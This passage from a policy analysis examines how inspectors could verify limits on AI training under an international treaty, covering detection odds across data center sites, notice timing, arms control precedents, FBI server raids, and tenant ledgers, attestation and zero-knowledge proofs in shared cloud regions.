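C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that miss all the prohibited work. With three teams and ten sites, there are 120 possible choices. If one site is doing prohibited work, 84 of those choices miss it, which leaves a 30% chance of inspecting it. If four sites are doing prohibited work, only 20 choices miss them all, and the chance of inspecting at least one rises to 83%.

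| Sites involved, out of ten | One team | Three teams | Five teams | Seven teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 78% | 93% |
| 4 | 40% | 83% | 98% | 100% |

Inspectors are therefore more likely to hit a run spread over more sites, provided it can't move. One hit is enough to prove a violation if a treaty bans a type of work outright, but if the treaty limits the total computation in a run, inspectors may need to see every site. The invented company's run on A, B and C used 35 million chip-days against a limit of 25 million, and no two of those sites together supplied more than 25 million. Three teams sent to different sites chosen at random from A, B, C and D would have only a 25% chance of covering A, B and C. For a run on three of ten sites, the chance would be 1 in 120. A hit would then be useful mainly as a lead, since records at one site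 may point to the others.

The IAEA uses a similar formula to decide how many items to check in a store of nuclear material. It calculates m by dividing the amount of material worth diverting by the average amount in each item, so it doesn't have to guess. An AI inspectorate could do the same. If each of ten equal sites could supply at most 7 million chip-days, a run over the 25 million chip-day limit would need at least four of them. With the IAEA's formula, inspectors would need to visit five sites to have a 90% chance of reaching at least one used in the run, though by the exact formula four are enough.

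Inspectors may also choose the right site but fail to recognize prohibited work there. If they spot it only half the time, three teams' 83% chance falls to 50%. Repeating the inspection improves the odds. Four independent rounds, each with a 30% chance of detection, give a 76% chance of at least one detection.

### Why the notice matters more than the arrival

These figures assume that each site still holds the same work when the teams arrive. If the state learns which three sites the teams will visit and the operator can move the prohibited job before they arrive, the chance of finding it can fall to zero. The operator could swap the job with lawful work from another site, which would take minutes to hours by earlier estimates.

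However, the operator can move the run only if enough sites are free of inspectors. If the run needs four of the ten sites and the operator has full warning, six inspection teams might find nothing. A seventh team would leave only three sites, too few for the run to continue. The operator could still save a checkpoint, pause the run and wait for the inspectors to leave. The inspections would then only delay the run, unless the inspectors had trustworthy records of earlier work.

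Inspectors therefore gain little by arriving everywhere at the same hour if the notices went out at different times. A morning notice for the home campus warns the company about an evening visit to campus C. Teams can arrive hours apart without losing much if one notice reaches every site at once and something prevents the work from moving in the meantime.

### Keeping the work where it is

The table compares four approaches for ten sites, four of which are involved. Except in the second row, the inspectors have three teams.

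| Approach | Chance of reaching an involved site | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify and visit the same three | 83%, or as low as zero if the work moves | The notice tells the operator which sites to clear |
| Notify and visit all ten | 100% | Needs ten teams |
| Notify all ten and visit three | 83% if the destinations stay secret and the work is still there | All ten sites have to prepare |
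| Disconnect all ten and visit three | 83%, and more with later visits | Stops lawful work too |

If inspectors visit every declared site at the same time, the operator can move workloads only to undeclared sites or rented chips. Visiting them all is practical for a company with three locations but much less so for a cloud provider with hundreds of buildings.

Notifying every site but visiting only some would cost less than visiting them all. Each site would have to preserve its records and keep its current jobs running, and the state would learn which sites had been chosen only when the inspectors arrived. An operator could still pause the run at all ten sites, in violation of the rule, but electricity records might then show the chips going idle at the same moment.

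The secret would be hard to keep if the inspected state provided the transport, as it did under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a team leader named the site at the point of entry, and the host had nine hours to get the team there. The company could copy its checkpoint in less time than that, even over its slowest link. An AI inspectorate would want its own vehicles, or teams waiting near every site.

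Disconnecting the sites would make secrecy less important. If every link went down when the inspection notice arrived, inspectors could visit the sites one at a time, and no site could send its work to another. Customer links would have to go down along with the links between sites, because a site could otherwise send out a checkpoint over a customer link, unless permanent monitoring already covered those links.

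Idling all 400,000 chips for 84 hours, the normal limit for a chemical weapons challenge inspection, would cost the company $67 million if it could otherwise rent out each chip for $2 an hour. It would also stop a lawful run across B and C, because 84 hours is about 30,000 ten-second steps, and even low-communication training normally synchronizes far more often than that. Disconnecting the sites for 12 hours while inspectors sealed the storage and recorded which jobs were loaded might be enough, and would cost about $10 million.

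### Borrowed nuclear material

The operators of two plants can hide a shortage of nuclear material by lending each other stock, so that inspectors count the same material twice. The IAEA has a procedure to address this, called simultaneous inspections, in which teams visit two or more facilities in a country at the same time or within a short period. The facilities may be of the same type, such as reactors that use the same fuel, or may handle the material at successive stages, such as a fuel plant and a reactor.

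This method would transfer directly to counting chips, where inspectors do need to arrive at the sites at nearly the same time. Suppose 5,000 of the chips declared at A are missing. The company could truck 5,000 over from C before the count at A and return them before the count at C. The borrowed chips would fill about 70 racks, and the campuses are 1,100 kilometres apart, so counts on the same day would expose the shortage.

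A plant that borrows fuel to fill a gap before inspectors arrive can do so only as fast as trucks can deliver it. An operator hiding a prohibited training run has to remove something instead of adding it, and can do that almost at once by stopping the job.

At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA can replace simultaneous inspections with short-notice visits on random dates. The operator sends operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors later compare these declarations with what they find. Because the operator can't predict the visits, it has to declare its activities before knowing whether anyone will check them.

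A mailbox would suit AI sites well. If each site declared its current jobs every hour, an operator that moved a run after receiving notice of an inspection would have to explain why the jobs no longer matched the last declaration. The operator could file false declarations from the start, but an inspection at any site on any day could then expose them. The IAEA's definitions describe these methods without giving their success rates, so they are better evidence that the procedure is workable than that it detects cheating.

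### Surprise visits in Iraq and Europe

UN inspectors in Iraq went further and gave no notice. The *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) describes the first three months of inspections by UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for checking Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. Its teams carried out more than 550 inspections, roughly six a day, at about 350 sites. Iraq nearly always let them in promptly, and they saw no convincing evidence that it knew of any visit in advance.

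The teams worked far apart on the same day. One daily log from the IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections, records a fifth team visiting a missile plant while biological inspectors flew by helicopter to an alcohol factory in the southeast. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that inspectors visited a record 11 sites on 14 December 2002. The day before, inspectors at a disease control center had found several rooms locked, and nobody there had a key, so they sealed the rooms and came back. Seals would also be useful at a data center for storage rooms that a small team could not examine at once.

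By mid-March 2003, the UN commission (UNMOVIC) and the IAEA had together made 750 inspections at 550 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. UNMOVIC had found some empty chemical munitions and ordered Iraq to destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The inspections show that a small inspectorate can reach many sites without warning, but not whether it can catch a program that is being moved, because searches after the invasion found no active weapons program. Iraq was also under threat of war and subject to a Security Council resolution, so its cooperation is a poor guide to how a major AI power would behave.

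The European Commission uses simultaneous visits to inspect companies it suspects of fixing prices. Article 20 of the EU's Regulation 1/2003 lets its officials enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. In March 2023, they made unannounced visits to fragrance companies in several countries. An employee of one, International Flavors & Fragrances, deleted WhatsApp messages after learning of the inspection, and the Commission fined the company €15.9 million. Surprise alone can't protect data that someone can erase in seconds, so an AI treaty would also need penalties for deleting logs after learning of an inspection, even where inspectors could not prove what the logs had contained.

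### Treaty limits on simultaneous visits

The main arms control treaties with surprise visits strictly limited how many could happen at once.

| Treaty | Yearly quota | Limit at any one time | When the state learned the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF (1987) | 20 for each side, later 15 and then 10 | One at working sites and one at former sites | After the team landed, with nine hours to deliver it |
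| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE (1990) | In the long run, 15% of a state's declared units and depots | Two teams, or more in a state with a very large quota | After the team landed |
| New START (2010) | 18 for each side | One | Within four hours of landing |

The INF limits applied to surprise inspections, but the treaty allowed up to ten simultaneous initial inspections to check each side's declared stocks. An AI treaty could make the same distinction and permit a simultaneous count of every declared chip when it entered into force, even if governments wanted tighter limits later.

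The CFE treaty limited tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons in Europe. Its *Protocol on Inspection* gave states at least 36 hours' notice of a team's arrival but let the team name the site afterwards. No more than two teams could inspect a state at once, unless 2% of the inspections it was due in a period came to more than two, which would take about 150 inspections. When a team finished at one site, it could go straight to another, with up to 36 more hours in the country for each extra inspection. This would help AI inspectors follow a lead from one campus to the next, though by then the operator would know they were coming.

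States used these rights regularly. By October of New START's second year, the United States had carried out 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Visiting one site at a time was acceptable because a government could not move missiles from one base to another within a few hours unnoticed. If an AI ran on four of ten sites, inspectors limited to one team would have a 40% chance of visiting one of the four, even if nothing moved, and inspectors limited to two teams would have a 67% chance.

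An AI treaty should count a visit to several linked sites as a single inspection. Otherwise, inspecting four linked sites at the same time would use up four inspections from the quota, and a limit on simultaneous visits might forbid it.

New START also let the inspection team leader choose another base or go home without using up an inspection if fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were there. AI inspectors who found most of A's chips idle could have a similar right to switch to C.

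### How many inspectors it would take

Older inspectorates give a rough idea of the staff required. INF surprise inspections used teams of ten, and CFE teams had up to nine members. Suppose an AI inspectorate sent ten inspectors to each of A, B, C and D, and posted two guards per shift, in three shifts a day, to watch the exits at each of the three locations. It would need 40 inspectors and 18 guards, or 58 people.

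Inspectors would also need drivers, interpreters, technicians and other support. At the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff in Iraq, 84 of them inspectors, or about 2.4 staff in total per inspector. An earlier IAEA count that included its own staff gives a similar ratio, with 111 inspectors among 251 people. The table applies UNMOVIC's ratio to the company and to an operator with ten single-building sites.

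| Operation | Inspectors and guards | Total with support staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C and D together | 58 | About 140 |
| Three of ten sites | 48 | About 115 |
| All ten sites | 160 | About 385 |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people. Inspecting the company's four sites at once would take more than half of them, and inspecting ten sites would take more people than the OPCW has. The IAEA is much larger. Aparo reports in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* that more than 900 people worked on safeguards in 2018 and spent nearly 14,000 days in the field, across more than 3,000 visits. If each of the 58 inspectors and guards spent eight days on the operation, including travel and rest, about 30 such operations a year would use all of the IAEA's field days.

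Pay could be a bigger problem than the number of inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But most of the team would count chips, trace cables and check seals. If only two people at each of the four places were senior AI engineers, the annual pay for all 58 people would be about $8 million to $31 million. Even $31 million is less than half of what the company would lose from one 84-hour shutdown.

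### Disruption and harassment

Inspectors could avoid most of that loss by leaving the sites connected. The CFE rules forbade inspectors to interfere directly with activities at a site, and disconnecting every data center would break sharply with that tradition. A treaty could reserve disconnection for cases with strong evidence of a prohibited run and otherwise rely on simultaneous notice, mailboxes and random visits.

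The equipment for disconnecting sites would also be dangerous. A switch that could take all of a country's large data centers offline would be a tempting target for hackers and a powerful weapon in a dispute. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Those parties should approve a disconnection before the notice goes out, because a debate afterwards would give the operator time to move the work.

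Governments may also fear harassment. A rival could request inspections just before a company released a new model, or use simultaneous visits to learn how the company's sites worked together. Quotas partly address this risk. Under the CFE treaty, states also did not have to accept more than half of their yearly inspections from any one country. An AI treaty could go further by letting the inspectorate pick dates and sites at random, which would prevent a rival from timing routine visits. Inspections based on a specific suspicion would still need a way to reject abusive requests, like the Executive Council vote in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

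### Fewer and larger sites

Having fewer sites would also reduce the burden. MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence would have governments bring nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

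Simultaneous inspection is easier when chips are concentrated in a few large data centers. Suppose a prohibited run uses four of 40 small sites. Three teams sent to different sites at random would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one of the four. If the same chips were in four large data centers and the run fitted into one, three teams would have a 75% chance of visiting it, and four teams would be certain to. At 16 inspectors and guards per site, visiting every site at once would take 64 people instead of 640.

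Consolidation would take time because some of the larger data centers may not exist yet. MIRI suggests that a treaty could start with data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and extend to those above 10,000 in the next 30. It acknowledges that a gradual approach would give states more opportunity to hide chips. It also expects that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find.

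Some governments would see a military risk in consolidation. MIRI notes that consolidation would make chips easier to destroy if a country persisted in breaking the agreement. This would help enforcement, but it would also give a suspicious government a strong reason to refuse. Companies would have practical objections, including the cost of moving equipment and the difficulty of finding enough power in one place.

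Consolidation also wouldn't stop the remaining large sites from training together, so inspectors would still have to notify them all at the same time. The detection formula covers only sites on the inspectors' list. If the prohibited run is at an eleventh site that nobody has declared or discovered, inspecting the other ten will miss it.

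## Inspecting a cloud region that many customers share

So far, the inspectors have had to examine only one company's work. In a cloud region, hundreds of tenants (customers who run their work on the provider's shared hardware) may share the same buildings. Most of them have nothing to do with the suspicion that brought the inspectors, and some may be hospitals, banks or government agencies with good reasons to keep outsiders away from their data.

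### Regions, zones and tenants

According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, each of the 39 regions in Amazon's cloud has at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with independent power, cooling and physical security. The zones in a region are many kilometers apart but within 100 kilometers of each other, and Amazon encrypts all traffic between them.

Microsoft has a similar scheme, though some of its regions have no zones. Microsoft's *The building blocks of Azure* defines a region as a set of data centers within a "latency-defined perimeter", so the boundary depends on how long signals take to travel between buildings. Microsoft aims for a round trip of less than about 2 milliseconds between zones, according to its *What are availability zones?*.

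Under the chemical weapons rules, inspecting a whole Amazon region would take at least three requests, because its zones are too far apart for one sensible perimeter to enclose them. Parts of the region may also be elsewhere. Amazon counts its Local Zones, smaller installations close to users, as extensions of a region, and its Outposts service puts Amazon equipment in customers' own buildings. The provider may also not own the data center. Google, for example, may lease some of its data centers from other companies, according to Google Cloud's *Geography and regions*.

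Inspectors who rely on the zone number in a tenant's records can end up at the wrong building. Microsoft numbers its zones separately for each subscription, so one customer's zone 1 may be another customer's zone 2. If the customer doesn't choose a zone, Microsoft may put the work in any of them. An inspection request should therefore identify buildings by their coordinates. The treaty should also require providers to disclose which zone number refers to which building. Microsoft already lets customers look up which physical zones their zone numbers refer to.

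A dedicated AI campus, such as one of Microsoft's Fairwater sites, is simpler to inspect than a shared cloud region, because inspectors would deal with one operator and perhaps one computing job. A cloud region does much more than AI. Amazon opens each new region with more than 50 core services, such as databases, storage and message queues, and usually adds SageMaker, its machine learning service, within a year.

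Suppose another provider has a region with 40,000 AI chips, installed 40 to a rack. One tenant rents 30,000 of them, and 500 small tenants share the other 10,000, an average of 20 each.

| Zone | AI chips | Large tenant | Small tenants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| East | 12,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| South | 8,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Suppose also that a treaty requires tenants to declare any training run above 2 million chip-days, a much lower limit than in the earlier examples. A foreign government suspects the large tenant of an undeclared run over the past 100 days. All the tenant's chips together could have supplied 3 million chip-days in that time, but those in the North zone could have supplied only 1.8 million. Inspectors who visited only the North zone could not establish a violation, even though most of the tenant's chips are there.

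### What inspectors could see at each level

A program called a scheduler decides which machines run each tenant's work. The provider keeps records of those decisions to run the region and bill tenants. Inspectors could learn something at every level, from the racks down to the tenants' files, but each deeper level would expose more secrets.

| Level | What inspectors could learn | What they might expose |
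| --- | --- | --- |
| Racks and cables | How many chips there are, and of what type | The provider's designs |
| Network records | Which machines exchanged data, how much and when | Which tenants work together |
| Scheduler records | Which tenant held which chips, and for how long | The size and growth of every tenant |
| Billing records | Who paid for the chips | Prices and customer names |
| Chip memory | The model and data in use at that moment | Whatever the tenant is working on now |
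| Storage | Checkpoints, training data and job logs | Years of the tenant's work |

The scheduler records are the best place to start. Inspectors could use them to confirm that the large tenant held 30,000 chips for 100 days, without learning what it did with them. To find out whether the tenant was training a model or answering customers' questions, inspectors would need its job logs, an outside measurement such as network traffic, or access to memory and storage.

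Even the provider may be unable to read a tenant's memory. Many recent AI chips support confidential computing, which runs a tenant's work in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes its purpose as keeping data confidential and unaltered while a public cloud processes it. This protects tenants from a dishonest provider, but it would also prevent inspectors from reading the memory.

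### When the FBI took the servers

Two FBI searches in criminal investigations seriously harmed uninvolved customers of shared data centers. Treaty inspectors would normally have no right to remove equipment, but anyone drawing a perimeter around shared hardware would face the same difficulty.

The first operation took place in Dallas in 2009. In March, agents raided Crydon Technology, whose owner said they took about 220 servers, along with routers, switches and power strips (Zetter 2009, *FBI Defends Disruptive Raids on Texas Data Centers*). In April, they apparently took every server at a second host, Core IP Networks, which had about 50 business customers (Miller 2009, *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center*). Some of those customers were phone companies, and the outage reportedly affected the system that locates emergency callers in parts of the country.

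The FBI defended the scale of the seizures. A spokesman quoted by Data Center Knowledge said that the machines were interconnected, so one company's information might be on another's equipment. The agent in charge argued in an affidavit that a thorough search had to be done in a laboratory.

One customer, Liquid Motors, managed inventory for car dealers. It had duplicate servers and a generator that could run for 30 days, but the agents took all its servers and its backup tapes. *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (Zetter, 2009) reports that a federal court refused to order their return. The company was not a target, but an agent told the court that others might have used its equipment for fraud.

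The agents also had reason to distrust the host. Core IP's chief executive, Matthew Simpson, said at the time that the investigation concerned a former customer. *nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) links the raid to a later fraud case, and Courthouse News reports that Simpson was convicted of fraud and destroying evidence and sentenced to 40 years in prison. Inspectors who depended on a cloud provider's records would need some protection in case the provider was helping the suspect.

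In June 2011, the FBI raided a data center in Virginia where a Swiss host called DigitalOne rented space. DigitalOne's chief executive said the FBI wanted one client, and that his company had supplied enough information to find the right servers. He told Kopytoff (2011), in *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*, that agents took whole enclosures, perhaps because they thought each one was a single server. He first said they took three enclosures. According to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011), he later said they took only one, containing 16 servers.

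The raid took the websites of at least 120 companies offline, and they were still down 35 hours later, according to the chief executive in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). Most of DigitalOne's customers were themselves hosts with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers. Many more people could likewise depend on the 500 small tenants in the invented region than the provider's list shows.

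Customers with a second copy of their data elsewhere did better. The bookmarking service Pinboard was offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days, according to its *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011). Another service, Instapaper, lost a server but not its disks, which were in a separate enclosure that the agents left behind. AI data centers also often keep storage separate from the chips, so inspectors who removed racks could stop a tenant's work without obtaining its files.

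In the hypothetical region, shutting down the South zone would stop a tenth of the large tenant's chips and cut off about 250 small tenants. Inspectors would do far less harm by leaving the machines running and copying only the records that concern the large tenant.

### Managed access in a data hall

Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to prevent this kind of harm. Under paragraph 45 of the treaty's challenge inspection rules, inspectors are to start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable. Under paragraphs 46 and 47, they must consider the inspected state's suggested changes to their plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. Paragraph 48 lists measures the state may use. The table applies some of them to a data center.

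| Measure | In a data center | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrouding equipment | Cover racks, labels and cables | Inspectors can't confirm the type of chip or trace the cables |
| Logging off computers | Close the operators' sessions and turn off displays | The chips may keep working, but nobody can see on what |
| Random selective access | Inspectors choose a few halls or racks to examine | One rack holds 40 chips out of a 30,000-chip job |
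| Limiting sample analysis to listed chemicals | Answer only an agreed question about a job | Both sides must trust whatever produces the answer |
| Admitting only individual inspectors | Let one specialist read the job logs | Nobody else on the team can check the conclusion |

Shrouding works at a chemical plant because inspectors can often get evidence another way. Paragraph 50 suggests partly removing a cover, or letting inspectors look into a room from its entrance. That look may be enough to show that a room contains no chemical reactor, but in a data hall it would show rows of racks that look much the same whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

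Logging off is worse, because a provider could log off every console in the region without breaking paragraph 48. An AI treaty should let the provider hide unrelated tenants' screens but require it to keep the scheduler records and the suspect's job logs available.

Random selective access is more useful, but how well it works depends on what inspectors sample. If they picked 20 of the region's 1,000 racks at random, on average five would belong to small tenants, and each of those five might hold work from two or more uninvolved tenants. Picking only from the large tenant's 750 racks would avoid disturbing anyone else. Picking random hours from that tenant's job records would be better still, because the inspection concerns 100 days of work and a rack shows only what is running today.

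Under paragraphs 42 and 49, a state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. For a covered rack, the provider could show which tenant used it and let inspectors compare the rack's power draw with the tenant's declared work. But if the provider never kept the relevant logs, the inspectors could leave without an answer and the state could still argue that it had made every reasonable effort. An AI treaty would therefore have to require providers to keep those logs.

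### Legal limits on searching private premises

Paragraph 41 requires the greatest degree of access compatible with the state's constitutional rules on property and searches and seizures. The state may not use those rules to conceal a violation. In the United States, for example, Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets the owner or operator refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

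The warrant must specify the areas, documents, data, equipment and computers that inspectors may examine or seize. A judge might well reject a warrant for "all computers in the region" because 500 of the 501 tenants are not under suspicion. A warrant for only the large tenant's machines would be easier to justify, but the government would need the scheduler records to identify them, so it might need one warrant for the records and another for the machines.

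The law doesn't settle who can consent on a tenant's behalf. It names the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of the premises, and someone who rents chips over the internet is not obviously any of these. The provider could probably let inspectors into the hall, but it is less clear whether it could consent to a search of tenants' files.

An inspection may not extend to financial, pricing, sales, personnel or research data unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it. Copying that exclusion into an AI law would be a serious mistake. Billing records are financial data, and a tenant could call nearly all its training logs research data, so inspectors would lose two of their best sources. The rule that samples taken in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory is easier to adapt. Inspectors could analyze sensitive logs inside the inspected country and take only the results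 home.

The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even if the warrant application is good. That power is hard to reconcile with the state's duty under Article IX to permit the inspection.

Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that the Justice Department would probably be unable to meet the constitutional requirements for a warrant. They were analyzing the first version of the bill, which would have stopped courts from blocking inspections. The law Congress passed later in 1998 does require probable cause, but it doesn't solve the practical problem they identified. A foreign government may base its suspicion on secret intelligence that it is unwilling to show an American judge.

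A treaty could reduce the number of disputed searches by making consent to inspection a condition of operating a large cloud region. Providers could pass the condition on to any tenant that rents more than, say, 1,000 chips. Small tenants would keep their ordinary protection, and the government would still need a warrant to search one it suspected.

### Records of who held which chips

The cheapest technical option is a ledger that records the chips' serial numbers, a code for the tenant, and the start and end times of each rental. Providers already collect most of this for scheduling and billing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a fuller version, in which a data center records what its chips did, inspectors verify the records, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

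In the hypothetical region, 40,000 chips supply 4 million chip-days in 100 days. If the large tenant's rentals account for 3 million, no more than 1 million remain for all 500 small tenants. Even if the small tenants had secretly pooled all their chips, they could not have exceeded the limit of 2 million chip-days in this region and period. Inspectors can conclude this without opening any small tenant's files, as long as the chip count and the ledger are right.

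Baker and colleagues likewise limit their proposals to large-scale computing, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. A tenant with 20 chips is far below that scale. The danger is that several small tenants may belong to one customer or join a run that also uses chips elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run.

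A dishonest provider could also falsify the ledger. This would be harder if the provider regularly deposited entries with the inspectorate, as operators do through the IAEA's electronic mailbox. Tenants could keep their own receipts, and inspectors could compare a few with the deposited entries. A tenant helping to hide a run would lie too, but the other 500 would have no reason to.

### Hardware attestation

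A chip with attestation can sign a report on its own configuration using a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone with the matching public information can check that the report came from a genuine chip and that nobody altered it. On systems with eight H100 or H200 chips, NVIDIA's reports cover the chips and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending confidential computing to a rack of 72 of its newer Rubin chips.

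Attestation shows that a machine is running in an approved state, but it does not by itself show that a job is lawful, because a tenant can run a forbidden job on a genuine chip. Inspectors would also need the report to cover the program, and they would need an agreed list of programs that do only one thing, such as serving a particular model. The large tenant's 30,000 chips would fill 417 racks of 72 chips, so if each report covered one rack, inspectors would have to check the connections between racks separately.

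The cost of confidential computing is uncertain. NVIDIA says that inference with it runs at up to 98% of normal speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a loss of 13% to 27% when serving language models on two kinds of Blackwell hardware. Most of the loss came from moving data between the chip and the rest of the machine, while calculations on the chip ran at almost normal speed. If all 40,000 chips were serving models and rented for $2 an hour each, a 2% loss would cost about $14 million a year, and a 13% to 27% loss $91 million to $189 million.

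There is less evidence on training, where the chips exchange far more data with one another. In June, Verma and Drean (2026) published what they believed to be the first public benchmarks on Blackwell chips, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Nearly all the earlier public measurements they found covered a single chip of the previous generation. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) followed in August with *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which reports tests of both inference and training.

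Security against a government is a bigger problem than speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. If a state extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign false reports. Baker and colleagues add that the states involved may not trust the supplier, and that insecure chips might need replacing. Attestation is therefore good enough today for a bank that wants to keep its data from a cloud provider, but probably not for verifying an agreement between two rival powers.

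### Answers of yes or no

The chemical weapons rules are a good model for limiting what inspectors learn. Under paragraph 48, the inspected state can restrict a sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. The equivalent for AI is a program that reads a tenant's logs inside a sealed environment and returns only a yes or no answer to an agreed question, such as "Did any training run use more than 2 million chip-days?"

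The program could run in a trusted execution environment on the provider's own machines if both governments trusted the chips. Otherwise it would need a separate facility. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that the states verify together and that runs privacy-preserving computations. They estimate that being able to verify data center rules would take five years of serious effort, which gives a rough idea of how far away this is. They don't give a price for a region of this size.

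Inspectors can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers if they may ask as many questions as they like. If they could ask whether a tenant used more than 500,000 chip-days, and then keep halving the remaining range, 20 answers would be enough to find the exact number of chip-days, up to a million. The treaty should fix the questions in advance and require a count of how often inspectors ask them.

The sealed program must also read genuine logs, so its input has to match an earlier record, such as deposited ledger entries or the output of a network tap.

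### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could let a provider prove facts about the ledger without revealing its entries. For example, the provider could publish a scrambled version of each tenant's total and prove that the totals add up to 4 million chip-days and that only one exceeds 100,000. With a few hundred entries, these additions and comparisons should take negligible computing power. But the proof would show only that the arithmetic was right, so inspectors would still have to establish that the entries were true.

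Proving what the AI chips computed is much harder. At the proving speed Cankaya cites for a 13-billion-parameter model, proving a million passes a day would occupy about 9,300 chips, nearly a quarter of the region. Proving the same model's training would be harder still, because each training step also calculates gradients and changes the weights.

| Option | Maturity | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
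| Ledger of tenants and chips | Providers already have most of the data | Mainly audits and storage |
| Hardware attestation | Available, but perhaps not secure against a state | 2% to 27% of serving capacity in vendors' tests |
| Yes-or-no check in a jointly verified data center | Years of work (Harack and colleagues) | Unknown |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the ledger | Known mathematics, but needs a trustworthy ledger | Probably small |
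| Zero-knowledge proof of AI calculations | Research on small models | About 9,300 chips for a million passes a day |

### One large tenant and 500 small ones

Suppose inspectors have the ledger and a sealed way to check logs, and the large tenant denies the undeclared run. The tenant says it used 19,000 chips for training and 11,000 to serve customers. Over 100 days, the training would total 1.9 million chip-days, just below the limit.

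The inspectors begin by counting chips in all three zones, because extra chips would make the whole ledger unreliable. They then check that the ledger assigns 30,000 chips to the large tenant and that the region's electricity use is consistent with the total. They have now confirmed that the large tenant could have broken the limit, and learned the small tenants' sizes only as a combined total.

Next they check the declared split between training and serving. The tenant loads its job logs into the sealed environment, which compares them with network records and randomly chosen hours of work. If 1,000 of the chips declared as serving (9% of them) were really training, they would add 100,000 chip-days and bring the run to the limit. If each random check covered one chip-day and always exposed a false record, 32 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

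The tenant might have rented the extra 1,000 chips through front companies instead. At 20 chips per account, it would need 50 accounts. The inspectors could first ask, yes or no, whether any small tenant exchanged large amounts of data with the suspect's machines and whether the same bank account paid for several tenants. If both answers were no, they could check accounts at random. If 50 of 500 accounts were fronts, checking 22 would give them about a 90% chance of including at least one, though they might not recognize it.

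If the checks found nothing, at least 478 small tenants would have had no contact with the inspectors beyond an entry in a sealed ledger. If the checks found a front, the government would have grounds for a warrant naming one account. Either result would be far less disruptive than closing a zone.

The procedure depends on a trustworthy ledger set up in advance. Without one, the inspectors could count 40,000 chips but would have to take the provider's word for who had used them. If a run also used another provider's region, inspectors would need to do the same checks there, and the two ledgers would have to use matching codes for the same customer.

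### Building AI data centers apart

Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, as a best practice. The simplest way to do this in a cloud region would be to put large AI clusters in their own buildings, with their own entrances, storage and network links. Inspectors could then examine an AI building without coming near a hospital's database or a bank's payment system.

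Distance would not be a major obstacle. Light travels 200 kilometres through fiber in about a millisecond, so an AI building could be 100 kilometres from the other data centers and the round trip would still be within Microsoft's 2-millisecond target. The provider could in effect make the building a separate availability zone.

The hypothetical provider could partly separate the large tenant from the small ones without building anything. If it swapped the large tenant's work on 3,000 chips in the South zone with an equal amount of small tenants' work in the North zone, the North would contain only the large tenant. The small tenants would have all of the South zone and 2,000 chips in the East. Some of them may have spread their work over three zones to survive an outage, and they would lose part of that protection.

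Separation would also waste capacity, because tenants on one side could not use chips left idle on the other. If this left an extra 5% of the 40,000 chips unused, the loss at $2 per chip-hour would be about $35 million a year. The provider would also have to duplicate some general-purpose processors, storage and other equipment, because AI training needs them too. New buildings would cost much more, so it would make sense to apply the rule to new large clusters first and let existing regions comply as their equipment wears out.

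A rule that only separated AI from other computing would still put the 500 small tenants in the same building as the large one, since they all rent AI chips. A better rule would separate clusters by size, so that anyone using more than a few thousand chips for months would have to use them in a building open to inspection.

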